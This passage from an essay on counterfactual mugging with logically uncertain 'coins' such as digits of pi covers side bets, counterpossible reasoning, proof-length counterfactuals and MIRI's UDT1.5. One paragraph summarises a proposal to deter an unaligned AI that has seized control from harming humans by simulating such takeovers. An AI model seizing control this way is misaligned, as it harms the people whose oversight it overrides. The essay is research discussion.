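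The participants also considered a selection rule that involves no chance. Omega rewards you if the ten-billionth digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It picked the position, 10¹⁰, because people have ten fingers, and it chose a reward over a punishment by looking up the letters of those words in the alphabet. The commenter was willing to treat this as an event with probability 0.3, provided one could verify that Omega really chose this way. The same would go for the tenth digit, which anyone can look up. Nobody could use such a rule to take money from the agent systematically, and the commenter concluded that one should keep paying even when the fact is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Here too, the alternatives can be consistent worlds, such as one where people have eight fingers and Omega might therefore have picked a different digit.

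The remaining possibility is that the agent has no idea how Omega chose. In another LessWrong puzzle, Omega's program calculates the first digit of a tower of five 2s, which equals 2 to the power 65,536. That digit is 2. Because it is even, Omega asks for $10, and if it had been odd, Omega would have paid $9 to an agent that pays on an even digit. The puzzle's author took the weights from Benford's law, a pattern in which smaller leading digits are more common. It gives an even first digit a probability of 39.11% and an odd one 60.89%, so paying is worth

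0.6089 × 9 − 0.3911 × 10 ≈ $1.57.

A commenter suggested avoiding the question of what would happen if the number began differently. The agent can ask instead why Omega used this number, and treat its doubt as ignorance about a physical fact, namely what Omega was going to put into its program. If Omega was sure to use some large tower of exponents, Benford's law applies. If it might have used a digit of pi, the agent has to mix in an even chance of each parity, and with a digit of pi paying is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 10 = −$0.50. With a prior weight t on towers, the agent should pay when

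1.57t − 0.50(1 − t) > 0,

or when t is more than about 0.24.

This proposal is attractive because every alternative is a world with ordinary mathematics, and the weights come from something the agent can have evidence about. The puzzle's author remarked that caring equally about two worlds makes sense if the problem stipulates it, but otherwise we don't know where the equal weights come from. But the proposal replaces Omega's offer with a different one. Omega says what it would have done if this number had begun with an odd digit, while the agent considers what Omega would have done with another number. If the agent learns that Omega would have used this number whatever happened, the agent has no alternatives left to weigh.

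### Betting on the coin beforehand

An agent that will pay Omega can also guarantee itself a profit by betting on the coin. A commenter on the ordinary mugging imagined two agents, one that will pay Omega and one that will refuse, who can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. If the refuser makes no bet, it ends with nothing. The payer bets $5,050 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
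| Payer's side bet | −$5,050 | +$5,050 |
| Payer's dealings with Omega | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Payer's total | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Refuser's total | $0 | $0 |

The refuser cannot catch up by betting too. If it bets X dollars on heads at even odds, it ends with X on heads and −X on tails. The payer can then bet X − 5,050 on heads (a negative figure means a bet on tails) and end with 4,950 + X on heads and 4,950 − X on tails, which is $4,950 more than the refuser on either result. No choice of bets can put the refuser ahead on both results. A bet at even odds gains on one result exactly what it loses on the other, so whatever the two bet, the payer's totals on heads and tails add up to $10,000 − $100 = $9,900, and the refuser's add up to zero.

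The odds don't have to be even. Suppose a coupon that pays $1 on heads sells for q dollars. The payer can sell 10,100 of them and make 10,100q − 100 dollars on either result, which is a profit whenever the coupon costs more than about one cent.

This exchange was about a coin, but the argument extends to the parity of the millionth digit of pi if somebody offers even odds on it before the agent can calculate it. An agent that would pay Omega bets $5,050 that the digit is even. If it is even, the agent wins the bet and pays Omega. If it is odd, the agent loses the bet and collects the prize. Either way, the agent gains $4,950. Only one of these cases is mathematically possible, but the agent doesn't need to know which one, and it receives its profit in the real world.

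Slepnev argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* that writing a successor that pays is the same as accepting a favourable bet on the digit. His AI has to trust its own probability of 1/2, whereas an agent using the side bet needs only someone who will bet at those odds. Such a person may be harder to find for a digit than for an untossed coin, because anyone with a faster computer can check the digit first. If a bookmaker knows the answer and accepts the bet only when the digit is odd, the payer makes $4,950 on an odd digit and loses $100 on an even one.

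The argument also does not settle whether the agent should pay when Omega asks. By then the agent has worked out that the digit is even and has won $5,050. Paying would reduce that to $4,950. The bet was safe beforehand because an agent that would pay could count on Omega's prize to cover its loss if the digit was odd. The agent no longer needs that protection once it knows the digit is even.

When the commenter proposed the side bet, another participant objected that in the original puzzle the agent doesn't know it may meet Omega, and that if it did know, it could commit to paying. According to LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging*, people generally agree that an agent should make this commitment if it can, and disagree only about what it should do if it hasn't. The side bet is an unusually strong argument for committing beforehand, but it gives no reason to pay to an agent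 that has made neither the bet nor the commitment.

### When Omega asks whichever way the coin lands

Chris Leong and Slepnev independently suggested a variant of the mugging, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent who pays does better however the coin lands, without any side bet. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whether it lands heads or tails. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

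| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Paying on this result costs the agent $100, whatever it would have done on the other. If it treats its other choice as fixed, it therefore refuses on both results and gets nothing. It nets $9,900 if it instead chooses a single policy covering both.

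In 2020 Leong applied this to logical uncertainty. Omega tells the agent the 10,000th digit of pi and asks for $100, whether the digit is odd or even. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on hearing the opposite parity. Omega only has to predict how the agent would respond to an announcement, and the announcement could be false. The digit is 8, so Omega announces an even digit, and an agent that always pays gains $9,900 in a world where pi has its actual value. Leong concluded that one should also pay in the mugging with a logical coin.

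A critic had already objected to the same inference for the ordinary coin. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the agent gains $10,000 in the real world by paying, because it would make the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. The critic compared this to two identical agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in rooms with different-coloured walls. We would still expect them to choose alike, and neither has to care about the other to benefit. In the mugging, the only reason to pay is to help a counterfactual self, so a person can consistently pay in the prisoner's dilemma version and refuse in the mugging.

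Leong agreed that paying in the dilemma does not commit anyone to paying in the mugging, but maintained that it still refutes the principle that an agent should consider only the possibilities that fit what it knows. After further discussion, he accepted the critic's point about linked choices and proposed a fix in which Omega asks for $200 on tails instead of $100. An agent that always pays then nets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, but it can no longer assume it would make the same choice at both prices, so it has to consider what to do in each case.

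This repair gives the agent a good reason to choose policies instead of single acts, but no reason to value money in worlds other than its own, because an agent that always pays receives the $10,000 wherever it is. When the digit is even in the original logical mugging, the payer loses $100 and gains nothing in the only possible world. A commenter on the digit version expected anyone who pays in the dilemma but not in the mugging to give this explanation.

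### When every branch has the same answer

The difference between a physical coin and a mathematical one also affects a debate about trade between branches of reality. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) concerns an AI that takes over the world because its makers failed at alignment, the task of giving it the goals they intended. Matolcsi proposes that civilisations that succeed should simulate many such takeovers and give ten planets to each simulated AI that leaves Earth to its humans. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in a simulation would then have reason to spare Earth. Matolcsi regards this as a trade between branches where humans succeed and branches where they fail. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who objects that a person can give humanity a 20% chance without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches.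 If success would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the successful branches have a total weight of about 1 in 4 × 10²², and Soares reckons that they could hardly buy one star for the rest. Matolcsi replies that the branching can start earlier, perhaps 200 years ago, and that the offer can come from any civilisation similar enough to ours to make it. This helps if success depends on history or on how well a civilisation organises itself. But if mathematical facts make alignment so hard that every such civilisation fails, no branch contains anyone who could pay the AI. The 20% would then express uncertainty about mathematics, like the 0.5 for a digit of pi. In a later exchange, one participant thought that trades might eventually reach worlds with different logical facts, but had no idea how to please anybody in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

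Without other branches, the caring reading can no longer explain why an agent should pay after it knows the result, because no possible world contains anyone who would receive the prize. Before the calculation, 0.5 was still a reasonable betting rate and could justify a commitment to pay, but this would be equally true if 0.5 were just a belief about the digit. The reading also loses its best ways to set the weights. Omega's selection rule can set them for a range of digits, as quantum amplitudes can for branches. If Omega was always going to use one particular digit, an agent that still wants a caring weight on the odd parity has to choose that weight itself.

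## Whether an impossible world is definite enough to care about

A caring weight affects a decision only when the agent multiplies it by the value of what happens in some world. In the ordinary mugging, that value is easy to find for the heads world, because Omega's rules determine what it would have done. It is harder to find for the odd-digit world, because the $10,000 prize can count in favour of paying only if there is some fact about how Omega and the agent would behave if a digit of pi were different.

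### Hearing that the digit is even, and checking that it is

Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd, and Omega must decide whether the agent has earned the prize. Omega could ask what the agent would do if told that the digit is even. This question has a definite answer, because Omega can run the agent's program on that message and see whether it pays. Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if the digit were even and the agent had checked it. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argued that this second question has no answer, because an agent that checked would have found the digit to be odd. Omega could also ask what the agent would do if its checking procedure malfunctioned, but then the agent would be doubting its own faculties rather than considering a different pi.

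The outcome depends on which question Omega asks. In 2012 a commenter described to Slepnev a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. The same program had already come up in the exchange that led Nesov to write his 2009 post. It wins whether the digit is odd or even if Omega merely runs an honest copy of it, and the participant who described it in that earlier exchange saw no reason why an agent should ignore its own calculations.

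Nesov replied that Omega is not predicting what the agent will really do. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, he works through the case of the 10,001st digit, which is a 5, so that Omega owes the prize to anyone who would have paid on an even digit. The agent's program contains the instruction

if Is_Odd(Pi(10001)), then give $100,

where Pi(n) is a procedure that calculates the nth digit. Run normally, the program gives $100. Omega performs what Nesov calls surgery on it, replacing the whole test with the value "false", and runs the result. The altered program gives nothing, so the agent gets no prize. An agent that pays whatever its test returns would pass.

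Nesov considers this the same operation that Omega performs with a physical coin, when it takes an agent that has seen heads and substitutes "tails". He pointed out that the surgery introduces no contradiction, because Omega replaces the procedure with another value rather than making it calculate a wrong digit, and the resulting code is valid. This gives Omega a definite answer, but the answer describes how an altered program behaves in a world where the digit is still 5. An agent can take an interest in that program because its prize depends on it, without caring about any world where pi is different.

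Omega also has to find the right place to intervene. The result of a coin toss enters the agent as a separate input, while knowledge about a digit may be anywhere in its program. One reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Multiplying digit by digit gives 30 plus 8, or 38, but adding three 13s still gives 39 because it never uses 3 × 3. The reader also wondered about binary multiplication, which uses different steps. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", meaning that the fact must have a location in some particular system before anyone can change it there.

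Another commenter asked whether one should still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the number 0, and how Omega would work out what happens in a world where 0 is odd. The commenter concluded that "there is no objective answer" to such questions, even given the agent's source code, so Omega's answer must depend on more or less arbitrary details of its program. An agent that knew those details, and expected a large enough reward, would rewrite itself so that this particular Omega gave the right answer. The commenter argued that if a decision theory has to handle all such problems, then no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent.

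Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. The 10,000th digit of pi has little to do with the rest of what an agent knows, so its influence is fairly easy to trace. Whether 1 is even affects nearly everything, so the surgery would be hard and not at all obvious, but he believed the idea would generalise. The commenter's objection seems right about 0 and 1, where nobody has described the surgery. With a digit of pi, the puzzle can be made definite by specifying which operation Omega performs. That specification, rather than whether the digit is odd or even, then determines what the agent would have done.

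Another suggestion in the same thread was that the agent's doubt might really be about its own source code. An agent that knows about the surgery, and whose test has just returned "even", cannot tell whether the digit is even or whether the agent itself is the altered copy, running because the digit is odd. It should therefore act as if it does not know the digit, and pay. This view is attractive partly because the agent can still believe that a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. But the doubt lasts only while the agent cannot detect the surgery. If Omega had altered just one method of checking the digit, an agent that used several unrelated methods would detect the change.

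Dai's bargain between the paperclip and staples maximisers avoids part of this difficulty. A reply under Slepnev's post noted that one can state the bargain without settling what either agent would do in a world that is impossible for the other. But each agent has to form a view about that to decide whether to hand over control, so the difficulty returns when one tries to solve the problem.

### Why a contradiction proves too much

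In classical logic, we can't find out what happens in the odd-digit world by assuming that the digit is odd and seeing what follows, because everything follows. In the story where the digit is even, arithmetic proves "the digit is even". It follows that either the digit is even or Omega pays a million dollars, because an "either-or" claim is true whenever one of its parts is. But we assumed that the digit is not even, so the other part must be true, and Omega pays a million dollars. The same valid steps also prove that Omega pays nothing. Logicians call the rule that a contradiction implies everything the principle of explosion.

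People often reason from impossible assumptions without running into this problem. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a 2015 conference paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, mentions the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If P equaled NP, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. This conditional seems to remain valid even after a proof that P ≠ NP. Yet by the principle of explosion, all conditionals that start from the false assumption that P = NP are equally valid in a purely formal sense.

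Philosophers disagree about whether to trust the intuition here. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the orthodox view that every counterpossible is true. On the usual account, the truth of "if A were so, B would be so" depends only on whether B holds at the relevant possible worlds where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever B is, so all the conditionals that begin with A must have the same truth value. One of them, "if A were so, A would be so", is surely true, so all of them are.

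The best-known kind of counterexample comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Nearly everyone would say that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Williamson holds that "they would have cared" is also true, and attributes our reluctance to accept it to a fallible rule of thumb for judging conditionals. He denies that this makes counterpossibles trivial or meaningless. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on his view, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing it, because a claim must be more than true to be used in a proof.

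Williamson is not writing about preferences, but his view has a consequence for them. On his view, "if the digit were odd, a payer would receive $10,000" and "if the digit were odd, a payer would receive nothing" are both true. An agent can understand both and prefer the first, but it cannot use the truth of the first as a reason to pay, because the second is equally true.

Nolan and others, including the philosopher Francesco Berto, still look at the nearest worlds but include impossible ones. In *Semantics for Counterpossibles*, the conditional "if A, then B" is true if some worlds where A and B both hold, possible or not, are closer to ours than any where A holds without B. Its example is the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who distrusted the law of the excluded middle, which says that every claim is either true or not. In the closest worlds that contain a counterexample to the law, Brouwer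 holds the same opinions as in ours. So "if there were a counterexample to the law, Brouwer would have been right to distrust it" is true, and the same conditional with "wrong" in place of "right" is not. For a similar reason, the sick children would not care about Hobbes's secret construction.

This allows for the preference that Williamson's view leaves without support. There are impossible worlds where the digit is odd and Omega keeps to its rules, others where it breaks them, and others where every calculator gives a different answer. If the first kind are closest, someone who pays would have received $10,000 had the digit been odd, and an agent may care about that. But the agent now needs to order impossible worlds by closeness. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* suggests that arguably no single ordering works in every case, and that people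 should develop orderings for particular applications. For the mugging, the natural choice is the ordering that keeps Omega's rules fixed, but it gives the expected answer because whoever chose it already had that answer in mind.

Kocurek discusses functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theories, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a different output. That sounds like a question about an impossible world, since an algorithm's output is a mathematical fact. Kocurek observes that most people do not know which algorithm they use, and might have used another one. For them, "my algorithm recommends paying" can describe an ordinary possibility. An AI that knows its own code may not be able to interpret the sentence this way. This interpretation also doesn't help with pi, because "the millionth digit of pi" picks out the same digit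 in every possible world, while "the digit that Omega looked up" may not.

An agent that wants to calculate expected values also needs probabilities under the impossible assumption. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised the worry that these might break the laws of probability. If the agent supposes that a claim is both true and not true, it seems that the claim and its negation should each get probability 1, but the laws require the two probabilities to add up to 1. Kocurek responds by distinguishing the agent's "not" from the "not" that a theorist uses to state the laws. Under the supposition, the agent's "not" may mean something else, in which case no law is broken.

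More generally, Kocurek treats reasoning from an impossibility as a temporary change in what words mean. To ask what would follow if the digit were odd, one looks for other interpretations of "pi", "odd" and so on that make the sentence true, then checks what else is true on those interpretations. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak had earlier shown that, for a simple language of conditionals, this gives the same logic as impossible worlds do. This neatly avoids the contradiction, but it gives the agent the wrong thing to care about, because the world the agent has found is a possible one described in altered language, and pi is the same there as it is here. Kocurek also grants that agents consider only a few reasonable reinterpretations, and that which ones are reasonable depends on context.

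Useful reasoning from impossible assumptions may not need any of this machinery. *The counterpossibles of science* argues that scientists can reason well from such assumptions without being committed to some counterpossibles being false. They reason from the "if" part to the "then" part and disregard the impossibility. An agent could treat the digit in the same way, reasoning from "odd" to "Omega pays" and stopping there. This would explain how the agent arrives at $10,000, but not why it should care about money that follows from an impossible assumption.

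### Preferring the shorter proof

A reply to the commenter who called the logical mugging undefined proposed that when impossible conditionals conflict, Omega should go by the one with the shorter proof. Suppose again that the digit is odd. Arithmetic then proves both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay". For an agent that always pays, proving the first may only require inspecting its code. Proving the second requires calculating a million digits of pi, deriving a contradiction and applying explosion. Omega should therefore conclude that the agent would have paid. People working on updateless theories already used this rule for agents that reason about actions they will not take.

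Somebody then asked about digits whose parity has a very short proof. An agent might be unable to arrange for a still shorter proof that it pays, and it seems unfair to penalise it for that. The reply was that a mathematical fact perhaps works as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. This restriction seems reasonable, but it means that what happens in the odd-digit world depends on how hard the digit is to calculate. If the digit is easy enough, there is no usable counterfactual for anyone to care about.

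*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows that the rule can also fail for a different reason. In its example, an agent searches for a proof and acts on the result. The short argument assumes that the agent took a certain action, infers that its search succeeded, and concludes that the statement it was trying to prove is true. Every step is valid, but the reasoning runs from effect to cause, like supposing that somebody pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" and inferring that a storm is coming. In a causal diagram, we can prevent this by cutting the links between an event and its causes before changing the event. According to the post, logic still lacks a good equivalent. So a short proof may be a sign that a conditional is the one we meant, but it doesn't guarantee this.

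### Theories with a contradiction nobody has found

In September 2013, participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, tried to build the logical prior that Slepnev had asked for the year before. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* credits most of the ideas to Slepnev and Paul Christiano. They wanted to assign weights to theories (sets of axioms), including those whose contradictions their creators had not yet discovered.

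They began from a method that Fallenstein and Christiano devised for consistent theories. It starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory already proves or refutes an axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. This gives sensible probabilities, but a theory that already contains arithmetic can never gain an axiom that gives a wrong digit of pi, because arithmetic refutes it.

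The workshop first considered relaxing the test so that the method would check only for local consistency, meaning that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction. A theory with the wrong millionth digit might then pass, since exposing the error takes a long calculation. But the method can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 lines, and the theory so far refutes some axiom in 90 lines and refutes its negation in another 90. Together these prove a contradiction in about 180 lines, which is too long to fail the test, so the theory has passed so far. Yet the method can add neither the axiom nor its negation. This happens only to theories that are already inconsistent, but those were the ones the participants wanted to add. They considered adjusting the probabilities afterwards, but could not guarantee that the probabilities would converge instead of oscillating, and gave up the idea.

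Next they tried giving every theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it passes a test drawn at random from the many local tests a consistent theory would pass. These theories answer every question, though perhaps inconsistently, and those with quality 1 are the consistent ones. A statement gets the quality of the best theory that contains it. One can then try saying that A would lead to B if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone, which means that at least one of the best theories containing A also contains B.

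The proposed definition gives no usable answer when the best theories disagree. Peano arithmetic does not settle whether it is consistent. Adding either the claim that it is consistent or the claim that it is not gives a theory of quality 1, so Peano arithmetic would lead to both claims. The definition fails here even though this example, unlike the odd-digit world, assumes nothing impossible.

The successful attempt went back to the length of proofs. Let A() be the action that the agent's program returns and U() the resulting utility. There is often a natural proof of what U() would be if the agent took some action it will not take. There are also spurious proofs, which use a simulation of the agent to show that it does not take the action, so that any conclusion follows from assuming it does. Spurious proofs are usually longer, so the participants imagined generating proofs at random, with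 shorter ones more likely, and throwing away the invalid ones. Each remaining proof that X implies Y is an arrow from X to Y. Among the arrows from "A() = a" to any statement about U(), the share that end at "U() = u" is the probability of utility u given action a.

Suppose that each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of appearing, and that the only two relevant proofs have 10 and 13 symbols. The shorter proof is then eight times as likely to appear, so its conclusion gets probability 8/9. If the agent actually takes the action and the theory is consistent, all the arrows lead to the same utility, which gets probability 1.

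The recipe does not require the theory to be consistent, since proofs in an inconsistent theory can be sampled like any others. The agent can therefore take a weighted collection of theories, some inconsistent, and combine the arrows from all of them. Explosion still applies, but in the theory with a false millionth digit, a proof that uses it must first calculate the digit, and proofs that long are almost never sampled. If the false axiom were "the first decimal digit of pi is even", a contradiction would be easy to derive, and short proofs would lead from any action to many different utilities. So an inconsistent theory behaves like a definite alternative only when deriving a contradiction takes a long proof.

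### Two theories that disagree about one digit

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two theories, E and O. Both include Peano arithmetic, but E adds the axiom that the millionth digit of pi is even, and O adds the axiom that it is odd. In the story, O is inconsistent, but deriving a contradiction from it takes a long proof. The agent may face either the mugging or a simple bet, with the same stakes, that the digit is odd.

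If the agent simply chooses which answer to return, it accepts the bet, because accepting is worth $4,950 by its weights. It then loses $100 on a digit that it could have calculated. The fixed weights that make it pay in the mugging also make it take this bet without checking the digit.

The repair is to let the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer to return. The notes call this version UDT1.5. The agent looks for a program B with the highest expected utility, runs it, and returns its output. The expectation comes from random proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, then U() = u", drawn from theories picked at random according to their weights. If the agent has observations, it passes them to B. The table shows what the two theories imply, by short proofs, about the programs that matter.

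| Situation | Program the agent runs | Theory E | Theory O | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging | Pay without calculating | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Calculate, pay only if odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Straight bet | Accept without calculating | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Straight bet | Calculate, accept only if odd | $0 | +$10,000 | $5,000 |

In the straight bet, theory O has a short proof that the calculating program accepts, because the digit is odd by axiom and the program is known to calculate digits correctly. The agent therefore chooses that program. When the program runs, it actually calculates the digit, finds that it is even and declines. In the mugging, the agent chooses to pay, as Slepnev wanted.

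The calculating program gets zero in the mugging on the assumption that Omega performs Nesov's surgery. If Omega ran an unaltered copy, theory O would imply that the copy pays, and the agent would choose the calculating program. UDT1.5 does not determine which reading of the puzzle to use, so someone has to write one into U() before the agent starts.

The idea of choosing a program came from a proposal that Dai sent to a mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai was addressing a different problem, in which two agents play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and one has far more time to think. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent with more time may happen to simulate the other, learn what it does, and see no reason to cooperate. Under Dai's proposed theory, UDT2, an agent chooses both which program to turn itself into and how long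 to think before doing so. The agent with less time might become a program that cooperates only if both agents turn themselves into that same program before some deadline. The agent with more time would then have a reason to become that program too, even if it had already simulated its opponent.

UDT1.5 includes the choice of program but not the choice of thinking time. This may matter for the mugging, because an agent that keeps calculating before it chooses a program will eventually reach the proofs that expose theory O, and the agent described in the notes does not weigh that danger. Dai wrote that it was not entirely clear how to state UDT2 precisely, and when he reposted it he added that he was "not very happy with it currently".

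The sampling rule also has a side effect on the weights. It pools the proofs from all the theories before calculating shares, so a theory that yields relevant proofs more often counts for more. Suppose that relevant proofs about paying turn up twice as often in theory E as in theory O. Although the agent gave the theories equal weight, E now has an effective weight of 2/3 and O of 1/3, and paying is worth

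1/3 × 10,000 − 2/3 × 100 ≈ $3,267.

If the weights are degrees of caring, the agent cares less about a world merely because proofs about it are harder to find. One could avoid this by calculating the shares within each theory before applying the weights.

### What the constructions leave undefined

Soares and Fallenstein examine a simpler relative of these algorithms, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action it finds that provably leads to the outcome, using proofs in arithmetic. This requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which they accept because they want to define the best choice, not build a practical agent. More seriously, the method can give wrong answers even in tiny examples. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm evaluates the options of an agent that always chooses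 Low. It is provable in arithmetic that this agent never chooses Med. Because a provably false premise implies anything, it is also provable that if the agent chooses Med, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it wrongly returns Med as the best action.

The algorithm avoids this error when it evaluates its own actions. If arithmetic could prove that it never takes some action, explosion would give a proof that the action leads to the best outcome, and the algorithm would search for that proof. It would then take either that action, contradicting the original proof, or another one for which arithmetic proves the same best outcome. Since arithmetic is consistent, spurious proofs cannot lead it to a worse choice. This ingenious defence works because the algorithm's behaviour depends on the proofs it finds, whereas the digits of pi do not depend on anyone's search. Arithmetic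 proves that the millionth digit is even, and the same defence cannot protect a supposition that it is odd.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a diagram of logical dependencies, in which the agent would change the output of its own algorithm and trace the effects. An exact copy of the agent should change too, and so, presumably, should an opponent that mirrors the agent 80% of the time. But other programs may match the agent's behaviour without referring to the agent, or may rely on an imperfect model of it, and nobody has a rule for how far the change should spread to these programs. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by producing a different output, and how that would affect other logical statements. They do not claim that these questions have answers, or that a satisfactory general method exists. The same questions arise if we suppose that a digit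 of pi is different.

Later work has produced more methods. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) replaces the prior used in UDT1.5 with one intended to make an agent endorse the improvements that come from learning more mathematics. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* starts from an algorithm that uses a market of simulated traders to set probabilities for mathematical claims. It keeps a separate set of beliefs for each action the agent might take, and rewards traders for predicting what would be true if the agent took that action. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* represents mathematics as a network of statements joined by steps of inference. One difficulty with this method is that changing a statement and recalculating its neighbours can give different results depending on the route taken through the network.

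*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that searching for a correct procedure has been a mistake. It compares what-ifs about logic to probabilities, which became easier to study once people treated them as subjective and asked only what made a set of them coherent. A very broad range of views about what would happen if the digit were odd could then be legitimate. This would suit someone who already thinks the weight on the odd-digit world reflects how much they care about it. But it makes the contents of that world depend on the agent too, so two agents with the same weights and utilities could still disagree about whether to pay. Kocurek, who is more optimistic than most about counterpossibles, believes that the problem can be solved and that the best way to solve it is still an open question.

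None of these constructions specifies a single impossible world. UDT1.5 comes closest to giving the agent what it needs, and it outputs odds on how much utility each program would bring. Those odds can be quite definite about Omega's $10,000, because only a few steps of reasoning lead from "the digit is odd" to the payment. They become less definite for questions that take more steps to reach. Theory O implies by a short proof that every correct method of calculating the digit gives an odd result. But if someone in that world wrote out the calculation and checked each line, Theory O would also imply, by a much longer proof, that they got an even result.

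Ordinary possible worlds are vague too, but their details can be filled in consistently. Omega's description of the heads world omits nearly everything, including the weather and what the agent does with the money. There are many consistent ways to complete it, and an agent that cares about the heads world can care about all the results. The description of the odd-digit world can't be completed without contradiction. The agent can still rank policies by the first few consequences of that description, and so can act exactly as if it cared. But if it tries to care about how people fare there, it has to stop asking questions about their lives before the answers conflict.

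## Whether weights on mathematical claims are tastes or beliefs

An agent that can work out what Omega would do in a world where some digit is different still needs a weight for that world before it can decide whether to pay. Nearly everyone gives the two parities of a digit of pi equal weight, so people rarely ask where the weights come from. The question does arise in the puzzle about a tower of five 2s, where equal weights and better-informed ones lead to different decisions.

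There, Omega asks for $10 because 2^65,536 begins with an even digit, and would have paid a payer $9 if the digit had been odd. Let e be the agent's weight on an even first digit. Paying is then worth

9(1 − e) − 10e = 9 − 19e,

so the agent should pay when e is below 9/19, or about 47.4%.

| How the agent sets the weight | Weight on an even first digit | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for even and odd | 50% | −$0.50 |
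| Equal weight for each digit from 1 to 9 | 44.4% | +$0.56 |
| Benford's law | 39.11% | +$1.57 |
| Calculating the digit | 100% | −$10 |

The first two rows both treat the possibilities equally, and they disagree about whether to pay.

The puzzle's author does not think the weights can be derived from the two worlds themselves. An agent can work out what paying leads to if the digit is even, and whether Omega would be running the same program and what it would predict if the digit were odd. But each digit is the true one in its own world, so examining the worlds doesn't show how much each should count. The author therefore has the agent imagine not knowing the digit and ask what probability it would give to an even one. When a reader described a version in which the agent cares about the two worlds equally by stipulation, the author replied that the tower example was meant to show that one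 sometimes should not care about them equally. That "should" is hard to reconcile with treating the weights as tastes, because a person free to care about any world to any degree could just as well choose 50% as 39.11%.

### Why 39.11% and not another figure

According to Benford's law, the digit d comes first in naturally occurring numbers with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For 2, 4, 6 and 8 this gives about 0.176, 0.097, 0.067 and 0.051, so the first digit is even with probability about 0.391. The law provably holds for the first digits of the powers of 2 and of the powers of 3. But 2^65,536 is one particular number, and its first digit is not random.

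In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues explain why the frequency should still guide a reasoner that can't do the calculation. They use a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. Its third member is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, and they doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit. For someone who must quickly give the probability that the first digit is 1, they write, "the only reasonable answer" is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%.

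This answer requires that the share of numbers in the sequence that begin with 1 approach 30.1%, and that there be no pattern that a quick calculation could use to do better on some of them. If a simple rule picked out numbers that usually begin with 1, a reasoner should give those a higher probability. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that there is no such pattern but do not prove it. Unlike a taste, the figure therefore depends on a mathematical conjecture that may be false, and a proof that it was false would give people a reason to change the figure.

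The right figure also depends on how much the reasoner can calculate. The first digit of a tower of five 2s is much easier to calculate than that of a tower of seven trillion 3s. Multiplying 65,536 by log₁₀ 2 gives about 19,728.3018, so the number's first four digits are 2003. Anyone with a good calculator should be nearly certain that the first digit is even. A rough calculation would not settle it, since a slightly smaller number would begin with 1. So 39.11% is right for someone who knows how the first digits of powers of 2 are distributed but has not done this multiplication. Ordinary probabilities depend on the reasoner's information in the same way.

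Mathematicians give weights to many other claims they haven't settled. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, mentions that 1/ln N is a reasonable guess at the probability that a very large number N is prime, before testing it. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230.

In a comment on Yuan's post, David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, describes someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend then points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring, as a correct formula must. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but still gave the correct area for the ring. The person should now be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, sure. It would be strange to describe this change as coming to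 care more about worlds where the formula is right.

### Wishful thinking about mathematics

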